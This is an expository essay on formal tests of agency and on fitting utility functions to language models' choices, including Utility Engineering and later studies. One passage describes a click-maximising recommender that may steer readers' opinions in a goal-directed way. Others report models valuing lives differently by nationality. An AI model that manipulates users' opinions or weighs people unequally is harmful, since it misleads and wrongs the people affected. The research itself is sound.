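An economist can describe choices between programs as utility maximisation whenever the preferences are complete and satisfy cancellation, because the theorem then supplies the utilities. But those utilities alone leave out the wording of the options, which explains why the patients' preferences changed. If someone violates cancellation, no choice of states and outcomes of the kind the theorem allows will provide the utilities.

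Whether we can translate a selection function into utilities depends on what we assign the utilities to. The Keynesian judge can't be described by a utility function on winners alone, but she can be described by one on pairs of votes and winners that assigns 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. Hedges and colleagues concede that utilities can represent this judge, but object that the economist must work out who wins after each vote before assigning them. This objection applies when we assign utilities directly to votes. When we assign them to pairs, the same rule covers every context, and the judge herself works out who wins. This approach also works for the reluctant lawbreaker, if we give any illegal move that pays too little a lower utility than every legal move.

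Assigning utilities to pairs is not enough to describe the diner's choices. From wines at £10, £20 and £30, he chooses the one at £20, so it must have more utility than the one at £10. If the restaurant runs out of the £30 wine, he chooses the one at £10, so that wine must now have more utility, although neither wine nor its price has changed. His utilities therefore have to depend on the whole list. Once utilities may depend on the whole context, Dewey's construction works for any selection function that always returns at least one move.

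That translation preserves the choices but loses the rule behind them. If we know the diner picks the second most expensive wine, we can predict the choice from a new wine list, which we can't do from a table of ones and zeros for each earlier list. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Hedges and colleagues quote, objects that "as if" preferences can attribute desires to people that they don't have. Someone who refuses to steal may be following a rule rather than pursuing an outcome in which she hasn't stolen. But describing an agent by a selection function doesn't let us predict anything either until we specify which function, because some selection function fits any pattern of choices.

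### Games built from parts

When several agents interact, selection functions also let us change one player's goal without rewriting the rest of the game. In the game with your twin, each player gets more by being nasty, whatever the other does. We combine the two players by looking for pairs of moves where each player's selection function returns that player's move when the other's is held fixed. If both use arg max, only "both nasty" qualifies, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. If both instead want to match the other's move, "both nice" qualifies too.

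Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, writes the ordinary case as Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax, where ⊗ is this way of combining players. He then studies players who choose only approximately well. A move is approximately acceptable if changing each payoff by at most ε could make it exactly acceptable. With ε = 0.25, a maximiser may pick a move worth 9.5 when the best is worth 10, because raising the 9.5 by 0.25 and lowering the 10 by 0.25 makes them equal. Ghani proves that approximating the combined game gives the same equilibria as approximating each player separately, if we can always tell whether two moves are the same. For games played one after another, he proves only one direction of this result.

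*Compositional game theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) introduced *open games* to model such sequences. An open game is a fragment of a game that takes in information about earlier moves and receives payoffs from later ones, so fragments can be joined. *Morphisms of open games* (Hedges, 2017) connected open games to lenses, a programming tool for passing information in both directions, and *Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn) added chance and players who don't know everything about the game. Selection functions have also influenced the design of programming languages, as in *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (2025).

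Researchers can run these models with the Open Game Engine, a program that takes a set of strategies and reports what each player did, what their best move would have been and the payoff from each move. Cybercat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) explains how to make the program learn strategies. The engine returns each player's payoff, and a separate optimiser repeatedly adjusts the strategy to increase it. The institute had spent six months testing this method with a major airline, whose connecting flights naturally divide the ticket market into parts. There are strong guarantees that learning will settle on a best response if a competitor's pricing strategy is fixed, but few if both airlines learn at once. The institute expected the method to outperform traditional models but gave no results.

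*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes the wider programme, categorical cybernetics, as developing rapidly. The programme now covers the main algorithms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. These algorithms benefit from joining models together, but they don't need the more unusual goals that selection functions allow because, like the airline model, they are designed to maximise a payoff.

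## Mathematical tests of whether a system is an agent

A rock lying in a field maximises the utility function that gives 1 to lying still, and some selection function describes it too. To distinguish agents from other systems, we need a test that a rock can fail. Researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have proposed several since 2018. Most of these tests start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. Dennett thinks this is justified whenever it helps us predict the system.

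### Goals against reflexes

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a contest between two kinds of explanation. A *device* explanation states how the system reacts to each input. An *agent* explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If we start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device),

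where *M*_agent is the average probability of the observed behaviour over all the goals we consider, and *M*_device is its average probability over all the sets of reactions.

A falling stone is easier to explain as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo is easier to explain as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a full list of the network's numerical weights.

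Orseau and colleagues tried the method in a small grid with walls and four balloons, each a possible goal. Suppose the system moves right ten times along an open corridor towards the red balloon, with the other balloons all behind the system. Under the agent explanation, the goal is one of four and the error rate is unknown. If all error rates are equally likely, ten correct moves in a row have probability 1/11, so *M*_agent is about 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44. Under the device explanation, the system's reaction to open floor is unknown at first and has to be inferred from the moves, so the ten moves have probability 1/286. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore about 87 per cent.

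In the trials, a system that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, with odds of hundreds of millions to one. One that went straight to a balloon was classified as an agent, at about 940 to 1. So was one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because even a clumsy route around the walls was hard to explain without a goal. Another system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It counted as an agent only if the agent explanation allowed goals to change on the way. The method has to choose between the two explanations, so it gave a system that moved at random a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although neither explanation fitted it well.

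A ball rolling along the corridor would also get 87 per cent, because the list of device explanations contains no law of motion. We could add one, but the result would then depend on which explanations we think to include. Including every possible program doesn't solve the problem, because a short program can contain both a goal and a search for the best action, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed with their absurd explanations of human behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

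### Changing what the actions do

Suppose a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If we consider only what it does, it looks designed to stop the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects.

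In the paper's example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right (*D*). The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides in the opposite direction. Its final position (*X*) and the location of the cheese determine whether it gets the cheese (*U*). The causal graph is *D* → *X* → *U*. If the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 and going left with probability 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

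We then change how the arrows in the graph work, and give the mouse enough trials to learn about each change.

1. Put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time. The mouse should switch to going left.
2. Put the cheese back, but make the floor so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three-quarters of the time. It should again switch to going left.
3. Cut the arrow from *D* to *X* by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. If its choices no longer respond to where the cheese is, they responded before because of what they led to. *D* is then a decision.
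4. Restore that arrow and cut the one from *X* to *U* by handing out cheese at random. If the mouse now ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese, so *U* is its goal and *X* is not.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a complete set of such experiments recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals. Among other things, they assume that agents choose optimally after every change and always break ties in the same way, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The theorem therefore shows how to find expected utility maximisers in a system that contains them, but doesn't prove that any exist. It also requires different agents to have different goals. If a person and a robot share a utility function, the procedure treats them as one agent.

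A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. But the designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually doesn't. By this standard AlphaGo's network, with its weights fixed, probably isn't an agent, although Orseau and colleagues considered it a clear case of one.

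The test can also reveal incentives that a system's designers have missed. Suppose a system recommends articles to get as many clicks as possible, and its designers worry that it will make readers' opinions more extreme, and hence more predictable. One proposal is to have it maximise the clicks *predicted* by a model of each reader's original opinions. But if the designers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how articles affect opinions will change the model, and therefore the recommendations. The system adapts to how it influences people, so by this definition it may still influence them in a goal-directed way.

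### Scoring a goal against chance

Most real systems pursue goals imperfectly, so it is useful to measure how strongly their behaviour suggests a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better than chance a utility function predicts its decisions.

To allow for mistakes, they consider every level of performance that a system could reach on a utility function *U*. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in other respects. If only the current state of the environment matters for what happens next, these policies form a single family π_β. When β is 0, the policy is completely random, and as β grows, it chooses better actions more reliably. The score of a policy π is

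MEG_*U*(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (ln π_β(*d*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − ln(1/*k*))], summed over all steps *t*.

Here *d*ₜ is the decision at step *t*, *s*ₜ is the state, *k* is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let *U* be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The policy π_β moves towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when β is ln 2, so that value predicts the mouse best. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 1/2 yields an average of ln(1/2), or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the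 cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

The score measures the evidence for the goal over pure chance. If we start with even odds between the two, then after watching the 80-per-cent mouse make twenty choices, we should typically put the odds at about 47 to 1 in favour of the goal. Changing the scale of the utility function doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any outcome the system can't influence. But a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. We could give such a mouse a negative score, but we would then have to know which outcome counts as success.

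If we don't know the goal, we can use the highest score the system gets for any utility function of certain variables, such as the mouse's position. These variables must not include the system's own actions, because Dewey's function would then give the maximum score to every system that never acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues say that, for the same reason, it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

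One test of the measure used a grid where an agent has to get past a cliff in a strong wind. As more of the agent's moves became random, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell as the target area grew, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because more policies can reach a large target by luck. When the program searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, which looked like a strong preference for those squares.

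This score compares a goal only with chance, so a ball that reliably rolls to the balloon scores as well as a mouse that runs there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* could separate real goals from ones that happen to fit behaviour in one setting. Two policies that differ only in their first move can also receive very different scores, because that move may lead them to different parts of the grid.

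### Recovering a model of the world

Beliefs raise a similar problem. Savage's theorem derives probabilities from an agent's preferences, but it doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that we might be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random. The paper proves that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must contain an accurate model of its environment.

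The theorem makes three main assumptions.

1. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the complete current state and doesn't act at random.
2. Somebody can give the agent goals that consist of up to *n* steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences.
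3. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

None of these is an axiom about preferences. Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's policy alone, we can calculate an estimate *P̂* such that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof includes a method for finding *P̂*. Suppose a button opens a door 30 per cent of the time, and we want to extract this figure from a robot that always makes the best choice. We tell it to press the button ten times and let it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. If each goal starts with a different action, the robot's first move shows which one it has picked.

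When *r* is 2, the first option succeeds with probability 0.38, so the robot picks the second. When *r* is 3, the first option succeeds with probability 0.65, so the robot switches to it. It would switch at this point only if the door's chance of opening were between about 0.26 and 0.36. More presses can narrow this range. A robot that sometimes chooses badly may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

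For an event with probability 0.3 and an agent that does at least 90 per cent as well as possible, the bound on the error is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on the 10,001-step goals must have the probability right to within about 0.02. But for a rare event with probability 0.001, the bound for the better agent at 101 steps is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about the event.

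Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model. For example, an agent that always picks the lever more likely to pay out will make the same choices whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent.

To test the method, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the third assumption, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

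This proof shows that the model exists and gives a procedure for extracting it, which works for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions. But "contain" has a weak meaning here. The procedure uses only the agent's actions, so an enormous table of the best action for every goal would also contain a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even policies can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

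We also can't use the theorem to learn what an agent wants, because the experimenter supplies the goals. This is the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning, since we start with the goals and infer the environment. If we assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own picture of the world, the same procedure recovers that picture, including any mistakes in it.

An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), shows that agents that can cope with many changes to their environment must learn what causes what. The probabilities in the newer theorem don't always show this. For example, if two things always change at the same moment, the probabilities don't show which causes the other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the newer theorem to agents that can't see the complete state.

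### Where to draw the boundary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making some choices. It starts from a common definition of agency with four conditions and argues that each condition depends on such a choice.

- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
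- It is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal graph shows this depends on which variables we put in it.
- It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", so we need some principle to exclude goals like this.
- It adapts. A robot that turns left on green and right on red adapts to the light, but we could also say that it never adapts, because it always follows the same rule.

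The tests described above depend on such choices, as their inventors acknowledge. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's causal graph, the procedure in *Discovering Agents* classifies the mouse's position as something the mouse values for its own sake. Some learning programs have one part that acts and another that rates the actions. A detailed graph of such a program contains two agents, but a coarser graph contains only one.

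Some choices may still be better than others. Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a reference frame, a term from physics, where an object's speed also depends on the frame. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues say they have neither a mathematical definition of their frames nor a formal proof of their claim.

One reply is to choose the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations, which Abel and colleagues mention as a natural extension of Dennett's view. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, arguing that if describing a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, this is good evidence that the system really is one.

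Others doubt that predicting behaviour can settle whether a system is an agent. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) recommends looking for the mechanism that causes a system to act, which it distinguishes from predicting what the system will do. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if behaviour is our only evidence for agency, it in effect becomes our definition, even though it can mislead us about what is happening inside the system. Looking inside requires deciding where the system ends, and the same paper notes that this boundary can be fuzzy, especially when one system is part of another.

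### A language model in a maze

Behavioural tests are hard to apply to language models because a model may fail at a task from lack of ability, whatever its goal. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to correct for this by measuring how well each model could do what the task required. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting measure differed from task performance and gave similar results across tasks.

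False beliefs cause a similar problem. A mouse that wants cheese may go left because it wrongly believes the cheese is there, and an observer may conclude that it avoids cheese. Alexis Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025 that such gaps between an agent's beliefs and the world strictly limit what we can infer about the agent's goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) adds that behavioural measures work poorly when goals are vague or when several agents act at once.

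Arghal and colleagues therefore examined both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. They gave it text maps of 300 mazes and had it move one step at a time towards a goal square. It chose the best move less often in larger mazes and in those with more walls. But rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task itself rather than to accidental features of the layout.

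They also put keys in some mazes.

| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is no door, so the key is useless | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two routes are equally short, and one has a useless key | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, with no key | 75.5% | – |

In the maze with a useless key and no door, three-quarters of the model's mistakes were moves towards the key. Where the two routes were equally short, a model unaffected by the key should have picked it up about half the time. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key distracted the model. They also say that the key lowered its success rate in the last pair of mazes. But the difference was four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with only about 100 attempts at each maze.

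The mazes don't show whether the model gave the key some value or aimed only for the goal square and made a particular kind of mistake.

Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned about its next move, its activity contained less information about the layout and later steps, and more about the immediate move.

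With such a map, an observer can judge the model's moves by where the model represents the goal as well as by where the goal really is. But Richens and colleagues warn that when researchers train a probe on the correct answers, it can be unclear whether the map was in the model, in the probe or partly in both.

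## Utility functions fitted to the choices of language models

In the maze experiments, the researchers chose the goal. To find out what a language model prefers when nobody has given it a goal, we can ask it to choose between outcomes and see whether a utility function fits its answers. The best-known attempt, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), tested 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and concluded that large language models have coherent "value systems". Later studies of newer models confirmed that such functions fit well, but also gave reasons to doubt that the functions explain much of what the models do.

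### Choosing between A and B

The experiment used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question listed two outcomes as options A and B, and the model was told to answer with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer.

A model can give different answers to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question twenty times, ten with the two outcomes in each order, according to the conference version of their paper. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only roughly 9,000 of them, concentrating on pairs that seemed hard to predict. They set aside some of the answers to test the result.

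To turn these answers into utilities, they used a random-utility model, which allows an outcome's utility to vary from one occasion to the next. In their version, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of outcome *x* follows a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). Each time the question comes up, we imagine drawing a utility for each outcome and choosing the higher one. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

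P(*x* over *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *z*. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed frequencies.

### Fitting three invented answers

Suppose a model gives the following answers about £100, a kayak and a mug.

| Choice | When listed as A | When listed as B | Total |
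|---|---|---|---|
| £100 over the kayak | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| Kayak over the mug | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| £100 over the mug | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the square root in the formula equal 1 for every pair. The model chooses £100 over the kayak 80 per cent of the time, so their means differ by 0.84. It chooses the kayak over the mug 70 per cent of the time, so those means differ by 0.52. The means of £100 and the mug should therefore differ by about 1.37. With that difference, the model should choose £100 over the mug 91 per cent of the time, and it was observed to do so 90 per cent of the time.

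This prediction could have failed. If the model had 16 times out of 20 chosen the mug over £100, its choices would have formed a cycle that no three means could fit. Dewey's function would have fitted those choices too, because it fits any choices.

However, many systems could produce the same table. One might store a value for each outcome and add noise, another might store only the three percentages, and a third might imitate the answers of people whose writing was in its training data. A good fit shows that three numbers summarise the answers, but not that the system contains those numbers.

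The usual measure of fit is also lenient. It counts a prediction as correct if the model chose the predicted option more often than the other, so 11 choices out of 20 would count as much as 18.

The distances between the utilities come from the model's inconsistency, whereas Maria's utility of 0.6 for the film came from comparing it with lotteries. If the model had chosen £100 over the kayak, and the kayak over the mug, on all twenty occasions, we would know the order of the three outcomes but not how far apart their utilities were.

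### The results in 2025

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted 92.0 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Mazeika and colleagues compared this with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. On average, GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer to a question 90.3 per cent of the time. The random program's average was 58.7 per cent rather than 50, because twenty random answers rarely split exactly ten to ten.

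The fit was better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a correlation of about 0.76. Cycles also became rarer, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed one. If a coin toss decided each preference, a quarter of triples would form a cycle.

Completeness is harder to test, because the model could not answer "neither". Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences. But a model with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would still have to print a letter. Its answers might split evenly whether it was indifferent or unable to compare the two. Adding a dollar to the egg and asking again would help to distinguish these cases.

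The researchers also tested whether a lottery's utility matched the average utility of its outcomes. For example, they compared the fitted utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing with the average of the utilities of $100 and $0. The mismatch was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of about −0.87. The correlation was weaker, about −0.68, when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, such as each candidate's chance of being the winner if a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election. More capable models therefore came closer to expected utility, but the results don't establish that any of the models satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

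Another test examined whether models value a situation according to what it is likely to lead to. In one example, working hard gives Bob a 70 per cent chance of promotion and a 30 per cent chance of burning out, while not working hard gives him only a 20 per cent chance of promotion. More capable models tended to value Bob's hard work in line with its likely results. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that made promotion less likely if Bob worked hard.

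### The order of the options

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Critics took this as evidence that the experiment was measuring a habit of picking a particular letter. Mazeika and colleagues reply that models use a fixed letter to express indifference when they have to choose. If a model answers "A" in all twenty trials, ten in each order, it chooses each outcome ten times, and the random-utility model treats the two as equally good. To support their reply, they show that utilities fit much better when the data combine both orders.

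The better fit justifies combining the orders, but it doesn't show why the model favours a letter. Suppose the model has a slight preference for the kayak and a stronger, unrelated habit of answering "A". Combining the orders would improve the fit in that case too, because the habit favours each outcome equally often.

### The wording of the question

Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others, and put the questions after long records of programming work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes.

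Changes in meaning had a larger effect. The paper's most widely discussed claim was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate this, the researchers fitted a curve for each country, with the utility of saving *N* people equal to *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives. An error of 0.7 in that difference would double or halve the exchange rate, so the rate is much less certain than the countries' ranking.

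A critic reran these experiments with the published code. Each original option mentioned only the people who were saved, and the critic added that the people in the other option would die. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions.

One explanation is that the original question asks which piece of news is better. Jeffrey's theory also assigns utilities to news. But news that a thousand people have survived a terminal illness also implies that they were ill, so preferring such news from one country needn't mean that the model would sacrifice people from another. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that a model may assign little utility to hearing about a cure for cancer if it assumes cancer has already been cured.

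Mazeika replied to the critic that the questions were meant to compare the states of the world implied by the news, and that mentioning the deaths described different states. This is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the claim about trading lives less alarming. Mazeika also accepted that the models don't have one utility function for all purposes. When the models reasoned before answering, their exchange rates came much closer to one to one.

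The fitted utilities also depend on the character a model is playing, so they describe the model together with its instructions. In an experiment on political values, Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those for Donald Trump.

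### Two ways to ask about a price

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested the sizes of utilities more directly, using newer models, in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a description of a traveller or tenant and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The answers show whether a model's numbers fit one utility function, but they don't reveal the model's own preferences because they are judgements about somebody else.

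Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and at most $450 for flight Y, which costs $320. The person would gain $100 from X and $130 from Y, so the two offers would be equally good if Y cost $30 more. The researchers also asked directly how much the price of Y would have to change to make the offers equally good. If the model answers $60, no pair of values for the flights fits all its answers.

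Random variation could cause a disagreement like this, so Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions fifteen times and compared the averages. They assumed only that an offer's utility is the value of the item minus its price, and gave each item whatever value fitted best. They divided each model's questions into nine groups and tested whether a single utility function could fit the answers in each group, allowing for chance. All nine groups failed this test for five of the six models, and four failed for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B.

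| Model | Typical error, flights | Typical error, hotels | Comparisons where the two methods disagreed | Comparisons where they favoured opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 19.9% | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 19.2% | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 44.9% | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The errors are what remains after the best possible fit, as percentages of typical prices. The last two columns count only differences too large to attribute to chance. For GPT-5.5, the two methods usually gave different sizes for the gap between two offers, but almost never ranked them in opposite orders. So a ranking can be fairly stable even when the sizes of the gaps between its items are not.

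People's answers about prices also depend on the wording, and Ford and colleagues did not test people for comparison. Their result depends on the assumption that every dollar is valued equally. This may not hold for a person with a tight budget, and a utility function that allowed for this might fit some of the answers better.

### Preferences as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they strongly prefer, as we might expect a person to. They first repeated the forced-choice experiment on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The four sets of outcomes were about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and set. These figures describe current models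 better than GPT-4o's 92.0 per cent does, although the outcomes were different.

They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

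Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models could have done better work, because adding a plea for effort produced entries that won 76.8 per cent of the time and made a reliable difference in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" had a smaller effect, producing entries that won 61.2 per cent of the time.

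The sponsor had some effect on the models' writing. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, so the worse writing may reflect a trained reluctance to help with harm rather than the utilities fitted to each model's choices.

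This experiment shows that we can't assume a model will try harder for an outcome just because it chooses that outcome in a questionnaire. It doesn't show that the models have no preferences, since a conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. The models may also have treated the competition as fictional. Other behaviour may follow the questionnaire more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

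Mazeika and colleagues also tested free-form answers, with questions such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than picking at random from a large collection, but the models were still only answering questions about preferences, and their answers had no consequences.

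### Changing the number inside the model

The evidence supports the existence of a utility function that compactly summarises a model's answers, at least for one kind of question and one set of instructions. That is enough for the behaviourist reading, but the mentalist reading also requires a quantity inside the model that helps cause the answers.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for such a quantity by training probes, like those in the maze experiments, to predict each outcome's utility. In a Llama model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the probes predicted choices little better than chance. In one with 70 billion, they did almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the answers. The larger model's activity therefore contains enough information to estimate the utilities, but the model may not use that information when it chooses.

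Retraining a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. In free-form answers, the retrained model picked the outcome with the highest utility 30.0 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent before retraining. The new preferences therefore carried over to some extent to another kind of question. But retraining can change many parts of a model at once, so this doesn't show that both kinds of answer depend on a common utility.

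A more direct test would change the supposed utility and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In the invented example of £100, the kayak and the mug, we could alter the model's activity while it reads about the kayak so that the probe's estimate of the kayak's utility rises by 0.5. If the model uses this quantity to choose, three things should happen.

1. It should choose £100 over the kayak about 63 per cent of the time instead of 80.
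2. It should choose the kayak over the mug about 85 per cent of the time instead of 70.
3. If its utilities for lotteries are averages, the utility of an even chance of the kayak or nothing should rise by 0.25.

The effects should be the same whichever option comes first and should also appear with wordings not used to train the probe. Equally large changes in random directions should not produce these effects, and the model should still answer factual questions about kayaks correctly. If the choices stayed the same, the probe would have detected a correlate of the utilities but not a cause.

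Even if all three predictions came true, the quantity might affect only answers to questionnaires. To test this, we would have to give the model a task with real consequences, such as spending a budget on equipment, and see whether the same change made it buy more kayaks.
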